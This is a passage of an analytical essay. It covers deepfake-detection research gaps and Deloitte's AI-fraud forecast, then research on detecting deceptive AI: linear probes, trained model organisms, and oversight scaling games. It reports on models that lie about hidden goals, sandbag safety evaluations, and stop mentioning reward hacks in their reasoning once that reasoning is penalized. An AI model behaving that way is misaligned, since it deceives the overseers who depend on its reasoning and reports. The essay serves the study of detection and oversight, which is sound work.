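The strong prediction, that deepfake videos would overturn elections, failed in 2024. The weaker prediction, that they would influence some voters, is much harder to score, because a fake could change votes without anyone being able to prove it. The World Economic Forum's ranking can't be scored, because ranking a risk first isn't predicting that it will happen.

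### Did researchers build detectors for the wrong threat?

Raza argues that the field prepared for the wrong threat. Its idea of a deepfake dates from 2017 to 2019, when the best-known examples were face swaps of celebrities and policy experts worried about fake videos of politicians. Researchers built datasets of such videos, and later researchers used the same kind of data because reviewers knew it and could compare results. Data on the more common harms were harder to get. Phone companies and the police hold the recordings of scam calls, and researchers can't legally or ethically share collections of fake intimate images.

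Raza sorted 438 papers from 2017 to 2025 by the threat they addressed. Of the 389 that addressed a specific threat, 276 (71%) were about videos of public figures and 111 were about audio. One was about fake intimate images that people make of classmates or acquaintances, one was about fakes that spread through messaging apps, and none was about detecting fakes live. Ten of the 13 most cited benchmarks were also about public figures.

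Meanwhile, other harms grew. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed 13 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2024 and 3,443 in 2025. In South Korea, deepfakes of students and teachers affected more than 500 schools.

The paper counts are rough because Raza used keyword rules without checking a sample by hand and covered few security conferences. But the rules assigned borderline papers to categories other than public figures, and small errors wouldn't overturn a 71% majority. The argument also fits what the voice contests measure. Their entrants have minutes or hours to analyze a finished recording, while a victim of a family-emergency scam hears a few seconds of speech during a live call.

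Raza's evidence on financial harm is weaker. Citing the FBI, Raza says that voice-clone scam calls are the fastest-growing deepfake harm by reported losses, and that complaints mentioning synthetic media rose more than tenfold. But the FBI's count of AI-related complaints covers only 2025, so it can't show such a rise, and reported losses to family-distress calls were small that year. The records may miss many voice-clone frauds, so their growth is unknown.

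Perhaps the election disaster didn't happen because people had prepared for it. Raza gives three reasons to doubt this:

1. Journalists, fact-checkers and ordinary users caught the best-known fakes, and software mostly just confirmed their findings.
2. Platforms' reports on the 2024 elections don't describe deepfake detectors in wide enough use to have protected several countries.
3. Nobody has identified a dangerous fake that a detector stopped before it could spread.

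These are good reasons to think that detectors didn't prevent a disaster, but they don't rule out that the warnings helped. After two years of predictions, a journalist might check a suspicious recording sooner, and a voter might be slower to believe it. This explanation fits the fact that people caught the fakes as well as Raza's does. The 2024 elections are therefore poor evidence of what deepfakes would do to a public that hadn't been warned.

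Raza also accepts that the 2028 elections may turn out differently. Raza calls for new effort to go mainly to the harms that are already growing, but not for ending research on political deepfakes.

Some critics go further and argue that these harms aren't really deepfake problems, because scams succeed through social engineering and abusive images spread through badly governed platforms. Raza replies that voice-clone scams didn't exist at their current volume before consumer cloning tools. That is almost true by definition, and it doesn't show that the tools increased total fraud. British losses to impersonation scams fell over the same years, which supports the critics on payment fraud. Raza's reply is much stronger for fake intimate images, because students couldn't have made them on that scale without the new tools.

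### Deloitte's $40 billion

In 2024, Deloitte predicted that generative AI could enable US fraud losses to reach $40 billion by 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The 2023 figure covers nearly all losses from online crime reported to the FBI that year, not just AI fraud.

Deloitte scored each of the 26 types of crime the FBI tracks for its exposure to generative AI, then assigned each a growth rate. Losses for those 26 types add up to $12.35 billion in the FBI's *2023 Internet Crime Report*, where the headline total is $12.5 billion.

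Satish Lalchand, who co-wrote the forecast, has since described the baseline in much the same way. *Under attack* (Durrett, 2025) reports that Lalchand gave $12.5 billion as the total US fraud loss for 2023. The chart in the Korean edition, Deloitte's *생성형AI로 증폭되는 은행업계 딥페이크와 금융사기 위험*, also has a separate series for fraud without generative AI. But slides that Deloitte presented in Germany in July 2026 label the losses for the whole period, including 2023, as "GenAI-enabled."

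| Year | Deloitte's path | All losses reported to the FBI | AI-related losses reported to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12 billion | $12.5 billion | Not counted |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $16.6 billion | Not counted |
| 2025 | $21 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2026 | $28 billion | Not yet published | Not yet published |
| 2027 | $40 billion | | |

Deloitte's projection has matched all reported losses almost exactly so far, but it was about 23 times too high for AI fraud in 2025.

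Underreporting doesn't explain the difference between the FBI's figure and Deloitte's $21 billion. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that AI-enabled fraud actually cost $6.3 billion in 2025, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure but less than a third of Deloitte's. The Federation's total for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's.

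The accuracy of the total isn't much evidence for Deloitte's reasoning about AI, because simple extrapolation would have been about as accurate. Losses reported to the FBI grew by about 37% a year from 2019 to 2023, and by 22% in the last of those years. If losses had continued to grow at those rates, they would have reached $23.6 billion or $18.6 billion, respectively, in 2025. The actual figure is near the middle of that range.

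The growth also came mostly from a different kind of fraud than the one Deloitte highlighted. Investment fraud rose from $4.6 billion in 2023 to $8.6 billion in 2025, accounting for about half of the total increase. In Deloitte's "aggressive" scenario, AI-enabled email fraud alone reaches about $11.5 billion by 2027. Business email compromise of every kind cost $2.9 billion in 2023 and $3.0 billion in 2025, so those losses would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach that figure.

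The $40 billion could still be too high even for all fraud. Deloitte's growth rate of 32% a year would turn $12.3 billion into about $37 billion. To reach $40 billion from the 2025 total, losses would have to grow by 38% a year, but the FBI reported growth of 26% for 2025. At that rate, losses would be about $33 billion in 2027. That is far above Deloitte's conservative scenario, which is about $22 billion according to Biometric Update. Losses will pass that figure in 2026 if they grow by more than about 5%.

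## Do these trends carry over to AI systems that deceive?

The clone of President Biden's voice deceived voters, as its maker intended. An AI system can also mislead the people who build or use it, for example by claiming to have done work it hasn't or by denying a goal it acquired in training. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) cites recent incidents in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, tried to mislead humans.

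Anti-spoofing detectors can't identify deception by a language model, because they look for traces of synthesis and everything the model writes is synthetic. A lie detector for AI has to determine whether a model's answer conflicts with what the model treats as true. Impersonation and AI deception overlap when a person tells the model to lie, as when a scammer has a chatbot pose as a lonely widow. Many experiments on AI deception use lies told on instruction because researchers can produce as many as they need.

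### What counts as a lie

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, define a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false. "Belief" is a slippery word for a computer program, so Hollinsworth and colleagues tie it to evidence. They count a model as believing a statement if any of these is true:

1. The conversation so far contains clear evidence for the statement, such as the output of a tool the model has just used.
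2. The model asserts the statement once researchers remove whatever pressure had led it to say the opposite.
3. The model could have done well in training only by absorbing the statement.

This definition leaves out statements that are true but misleading, which may be a large omission. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (Milkowski, 2026) examines 1,100 games of Among Us played by AI agents, some of them secret impostors trying to avoid being voted out. The impostors mostly equivocated and seldom told outright lies, so even a perfect detector of false statements would miss much of what they did. They equivocated more under social pressure, though it rarely helped them win.

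### Three kinds of lie detector

The simplest way to detect deception by a model is to read its reasoning. Many models write out a "chain of thought" before they answer, and a second model can check it for signs of deception. This can reveal a plan before the model acts on it, but only if the plan appears in the reasoning.

Another method uses the model's answers to unrelated yes-or-no questions. Researchers ask these questions after a suspicious statement and record the probability the model assigns to each reply. A simple classifier then looks for patterns that tend to follow lies. Pacchiardi and colleagues developed this method in 2023 and, according to Cooney and colleagues, achieved an AUC of 0.76 on lies told for a purpose.

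The third method looks inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds them up to get a score. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe a common way to train one:

1. Take a simple factual sentence, such as one about the size of the blue whale.
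2. Present it twice as the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer, leaving out the last five word fragments so that the probe can't go by whether the sentence turns out to be true.
4. Find the weights that best separate the two sets of activations.

The sentence is the same in both cases, so the probe has to use the model's internal response to the instruction. Probes also take little compute to run, because the model already computes the activations. A bank would have a similar advantage if it could inspect a fraudster's voice generator during the call.

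### Probes on unfamiliar kinds of deception

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained probes in this way and tested them on more realistic behavior. In some tests the model concealed insider trading, and in others it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). Natarajan and colleagues report an AUC above 0.96 on such tests.

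The same work reported that a probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses with a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the experiment and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. Correcting it reduced the share caught to 73.2%. Team T45's voice detector in ASVspoof 5 had a similar weakness, since it ranked recordings very well but failed at a preset threshold.

Later tests used more kinds of deception. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a large collection of honest and deceptive answers from six scenarios. Cooney and colleagues report that both probes and answer-based detectors did little better than guessing in many of its settings.

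Natarajan and colleagues tested the standard probe on ten datasets, some of them from *Liars' Bench*, using Google's Gemma 2 9B model. The AUC was highest (0.984) on a game in which the model was told to lie, and lowest (0.374, worse than guessing) on questions that pressured it to deny facts it knew. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson told to protect the company's reputation. It answered a question about the 737 MAX truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer. The researchers suspect that the probe had partly learned to detect behavior that doesn't fit the assigned role.

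The standard probe's average AUC was 0.689. The best single alternative raised this to 0.721, and picking the best probe for each dataset with hindsight raised it to 0.797. Probes trained on examples from the dataset itself reached at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets. The activations therefore contained nearly all the information a detector needed, but probes trained on other material didn't use it. The fingerprint detector had the same problem, and its performance recovered after it was given prints from 11 people.

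In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) examined why probes fail in this way. They trained a probe on role-played deception in a small Llama model, then tested it on insider trading and sandbagging. Next they split the activations into 100 components, the main directions in which the activations vary, and trained new probes on the same role-play data using only some of the components.

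| Unseen deception | AUC with full activations | AUC with components another AI model chose | AUC with components chosen using labeled examples of the unseen kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report that hides insider trading | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 |

The last column is an upper bound because it relies on labeled examples of the deception being tested, which wouldn't exist for a new kind of deception. That result needed only about 15 components, so the original probe had the right information available but relied on features specific to role-play. The AI model chose its components using descriptions of what each seemed to represent. Its choices closed most of the gap for insider trading but only a quarter of it for sandbagging, which differs most from the training data.

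*Rift* (2026) finds that a deception signal in small models transfers between languages. The prompts with instructions to lie were longer than the honest ones, so a probe for the signal could have done well by detecting length, much as voice detectors did well by relying on silences. When the researchers padded the honest prompts to the same length, the signal still transferred between languages, but transfer between model families held up less well.

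*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) may reconcile these results. It finds that some of a model's internal directions for truth are general and others apply only to particular subjects or situations. A probe can therefore work on many datasets and fail badly on the next, and even a broadly trained detector may miss new types of deception.

### Lies that come from training

Developers worry most about a model that acquires a goal in training and hides it. Few natural examples have been confirmed, so researchers build "model organisms", models deliberately trained to keep a secret. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 of these from two versions of Qwen, an open model with 27 billion parameters.

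One model organism learned to assume that its user was a woman. When researchers asked it to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it used the feminine form of the verb and cited the user's gender as the explanation in its reasoning. When they asked whether it believed the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information, even though it had written in its reasoning that it knew the user's gender and should deny knowing it.

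Training a model to make a false statement doesn't necessarily teach it to lie. The model may come to treat the statement as true, or it may learn to repeat the words by reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of earlier model organisms and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. Lie detectors that failed on those models may therefore have failed partly because the models weren't lying.

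The detectors still did badly on their own models. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers accepted, which is 0.5 for guessing. The two probes and the answer-based detector had median scores between 0.81 and 0.85 for ordered lies, but between 0.50 and 0.65 for the trained lies. A language model that read the reasoning scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had verified each secret by finding it in the reasoning.

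They concluded that lie detectors might be useful as one auditing tool among several, but that high-confidence claims about a model's beliefs were far from possible. Results published four months later seem to weaken the second conclusion. Hollinsworth and colleagues assembled 163,016 labeled transcripts of 28 kinds, including deception games run with a sandbox that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso built in 2025. They also replaced the linear probe with a small neural network that reads several layers and many words at once. They report that their probes are highly effective in the setting where Cooney and colleagues' probes had failed.

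Their cleanest test used two models that gave the same denial of having a particular hidden goal. One had the goal and was lying, and the other didn't have it and was honest. The researchers removed the written reasoning, so the transcripts had the same structure. With a threshold set on the training data, the probe flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials. Its AUC was 0.995.

The total variation distance between the two sets of denials, which limits how well any detector can tell them apart, is zero for the words alone and at least 0.94 − 0.03 = 0.91 for the activations. Better voice detection cannot give a bank this kind of advantage, because the bank has only the sound.

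Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain hidden goal. The model denies it, and the probe doesn't flag the denial. If the error rates of 6% and 3% apply, the chance that the model has the goal falls to

(0.10 × 0.06) / (0.10 × 0.06 + 0.90 × 0.97) = 0.7%.

That would be a high-confidence claim, but it assumes that error rates measured on goals researchers planted also apply to goals that arose by accident in ordinary training. Those goals might leave a different signal, and asking the same model again wouldn't reveal the mistake.

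The training data also have limits. Most of the transcripts are artificial, only 5.5% include written reasoning, and another AI model checked the labels. If lies are rare, most alarms will be false even with a 3% false-alarm rate, as with the bank.

*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how much a probe's detection rate depends on the threshold. Its probe for falsified statements had an AUC of 0.979, but it caught 56.8% of the deceptive transcripts at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral conversation turns, and only 18.9% at a threshold that flagged 1%. If the scores had formed bell curves of equal width, the same AUC would have meant catching about 79% and 71%. The deceptive transcripts came from Google's Gemini, but the researchers replayed them through GLM-4.7-Flash and read that model's activations, so the probe had no access to Gemini's own.

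### Larger models

A better generator either makes impersonation harder to defend against or leaves the difficulty unchanged. But a more capable language model can make deception easier to detect with a probe, because the probe uses the model's own representation of what is true.

Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. When the models were told to lie, all four detectors did better on more capable models. The rank correlations between model capability and detector performance ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 would mean that detection improved with every step up in capability. Hollinsworth and colleagues also found that their probes improved as the models got larger. In tests on agents with secret side tasks, the probes slightly outperformed language models that monitored only the agents' actions, and used much less compute.

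These are good results for defenders, but the scaling result from Cooney and colleagues covers only lies that the researchers instructed models to tell. The models they trained to lie were all of similar size, so the study can't show whether trained lies also become easier to detect as models grow.

*Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) uses the lie detector during training. A model learns from judgments about which of its answers are better, and the detector identifies lies so that training can discourage them. With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the rate of undetected deception after training was 34% for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 14% for one with 405 billion. Those rates are too high for a detector that still missed only 1% of lies, so training apparently favored the lies it missed. Even so, when the detector was set to catch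 at least 90% of lies, the larger models ended up with less undetected deception than before this training.

The overseer can also be a separate and usually weaker model. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies this with games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from defeating its oversight. Every model plays both roles and gets an Elo rating for each, as chess players do. The Guard's chance of winning is

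1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)),

where G and H are the two players' ratings in their roles. With equal ratings, the Guard wins half the time. With a Houdini 400 points ahead, it wins 9% of the time.

The researchers then model how each rating changes with general ability. As an invented example, suppose a model gains 80 points as a Guard and 100 as a Houdini for every 100 points of general ability. If two evenly matched players each gained 500 points of general ability, they would end up 100 points apart, and the Guard's chance of winning would fall from 50% to 36%. If the Guard's rating rose faster than the Houdini's, oversight would get easier. For fake voices, the useful comparison is likewise whether generators or detectors gain more from a given advance in AI.

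### A penalty on written reasoning

Language models often learn "reward hacks", shortcuts that earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. In October 2026, Google described what happened when a penalty for such shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning as well. The account is part of its safety work on the Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The penalty affected a small training run that did not contribute to any released model.

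Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from the full report, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). During training, words about hacking appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, while features associated with hacking became 26% more common in its solutions. The share of the model's hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Anyone who monitored only the reasoning would have concluded that hacking fell by more than half, when it probably increased. A reader who noticed every mention of a hack could have caught 88.8% of the hacks at the start and 63.6% at the end. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, the number with no mention in the reasoning roughly quadrupled.

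Mentions of hacking stayed about the same throughout a comparable run without the penalty on visible reasoning. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, though the estimate of the effect's size comes from a single small run.

The volunteers who made fakes for ASVspoof 5 deliberately tuned their generators against practice detectors. Google's training of a model had a similar result, though nobody there was trying to defeat a monitor. The training lowered the score of hacks that the model discussed openly, which made silent hacks relatively more rewarding.

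A developer can try to avoid this by not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, whereas a bank cannot control whether fraudsters practice against its detector. But Hollinsworth and colleagues refer to numerous cases in which developers of leading models put pressure on written reasoning by accident. More broadly, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

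### How far the comparison holds

| | Impersonation | Deception by an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the defender can examine | The recording or video | The text, plus activations and reasoning if the defender runs the model |
| Who controls the source | The attacker, who picks the generator | The developer, who trains the model |
| Repeated trials | Rare, since the caller decides when to call | Easy, with the same question or a variation |
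| Labels for test data | Certain when researchers made the fakes | Uncertain, since they depend on what the model believes |
| Confirmed real cases | Some, mostly from frauds that victims noticed | Few |
| Effect of being tested | None on a finished recording | The model may behave differently |

The first three rows favor the developer. Repeated trials are especially valuable because a developer can ask a question with and without an incentive to lie and compare the answers. The Arup employee couldn't rerun the meeting with the fake executives' motive removed. These advantages belong mainly to whoever runs the model. A customer who uses a closed model over the internet may see only its answers, much as a bank taking a phone call hears only the caller's voice.

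Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds are valuable but probably insufficient. Cooney and colleagues add that the problem is partly circular, because researchers must establish the model's belief in some other way to prove that a statement is a lie. Their test sets therefore contain only lies that somebody could already detect. Fraud records similarly omit fakes that nobody noticed.

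Models also now distinguish test settings from real use more often, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). If a model were honest only when it recognized a test, a lie detector could pass every test without being tried on the lies the model tells in real use. Voice generators don't present this problem, though a human fraudster who knew about a trial might hold back his best fake.

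Detectors do worse on unfamiliar fakes, and this is the finding that carries over best to AI systems that deceive. Probes trained on one kind of deception often fail on another, even when the model's activations contain the necessary information. In both fields, detection improved with more varied training data and with models that have richer internal representations of the material, such as XLS-R for speech. Results from Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that one broad detector can cover more kinds of deception than Natarajan and colleagues expected, but the tests included only kinds that researchers thought to create.

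The warning about thresholds also applies to lie detectors for AI systems. One detector had an AUC of 0.979 but a catch rate of 18.9%, and a calibration error accounted for much of one widely cited result. The problem isn't inevitable, since the threshold that Hollinsworth and colleagues set on their training data worked well for hidden goals. Still, developers should judge a lie detector by its errors at a threshold set in advance, as banks should judge a voice detector.

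Lie detectors probably age as well, though differently. A probe's weights fit the activations of one model, and a new model may have a different number of activations, so developers have to train a new probe for it. Retraining is fairly easy if the conversations themselves show which statements are false, because developers can then reuse the labeled conversations. A smaller update could cause more trouble, because the old probe would still run and developers might not notice that it had become less accurate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* finds that training a model further after its initial training substantially reorganizes how it represents truth, especially for lies that flatter the user. To measure how quickly probes age, researchers would have to run old ones on successive versions of the same model. The estimate for voice detectors, about one percentage point of equal error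 rate a year, can't be used to predict the result.

The figures on attack prices don't carry over to AI systems that deceive, because a model doesn't spend money on each lie the way a fraudster does on each attempt. How often a model lies depends on its training, the situations it encounters and how much people use it, so the break-even formula for fraud has no direct counterpart.

Trends in fraud losses don't carry over to deceptive AI systems either, because those losses depend largely on what criminals and banks do. No comparable data series exists for harm from deceptive AI systems. If one did, a few large incidents might dominate it, as the Arup case dominated the Hong Kong police figures, and a year with little recorded harm would be weak evidence that the detectors were working.
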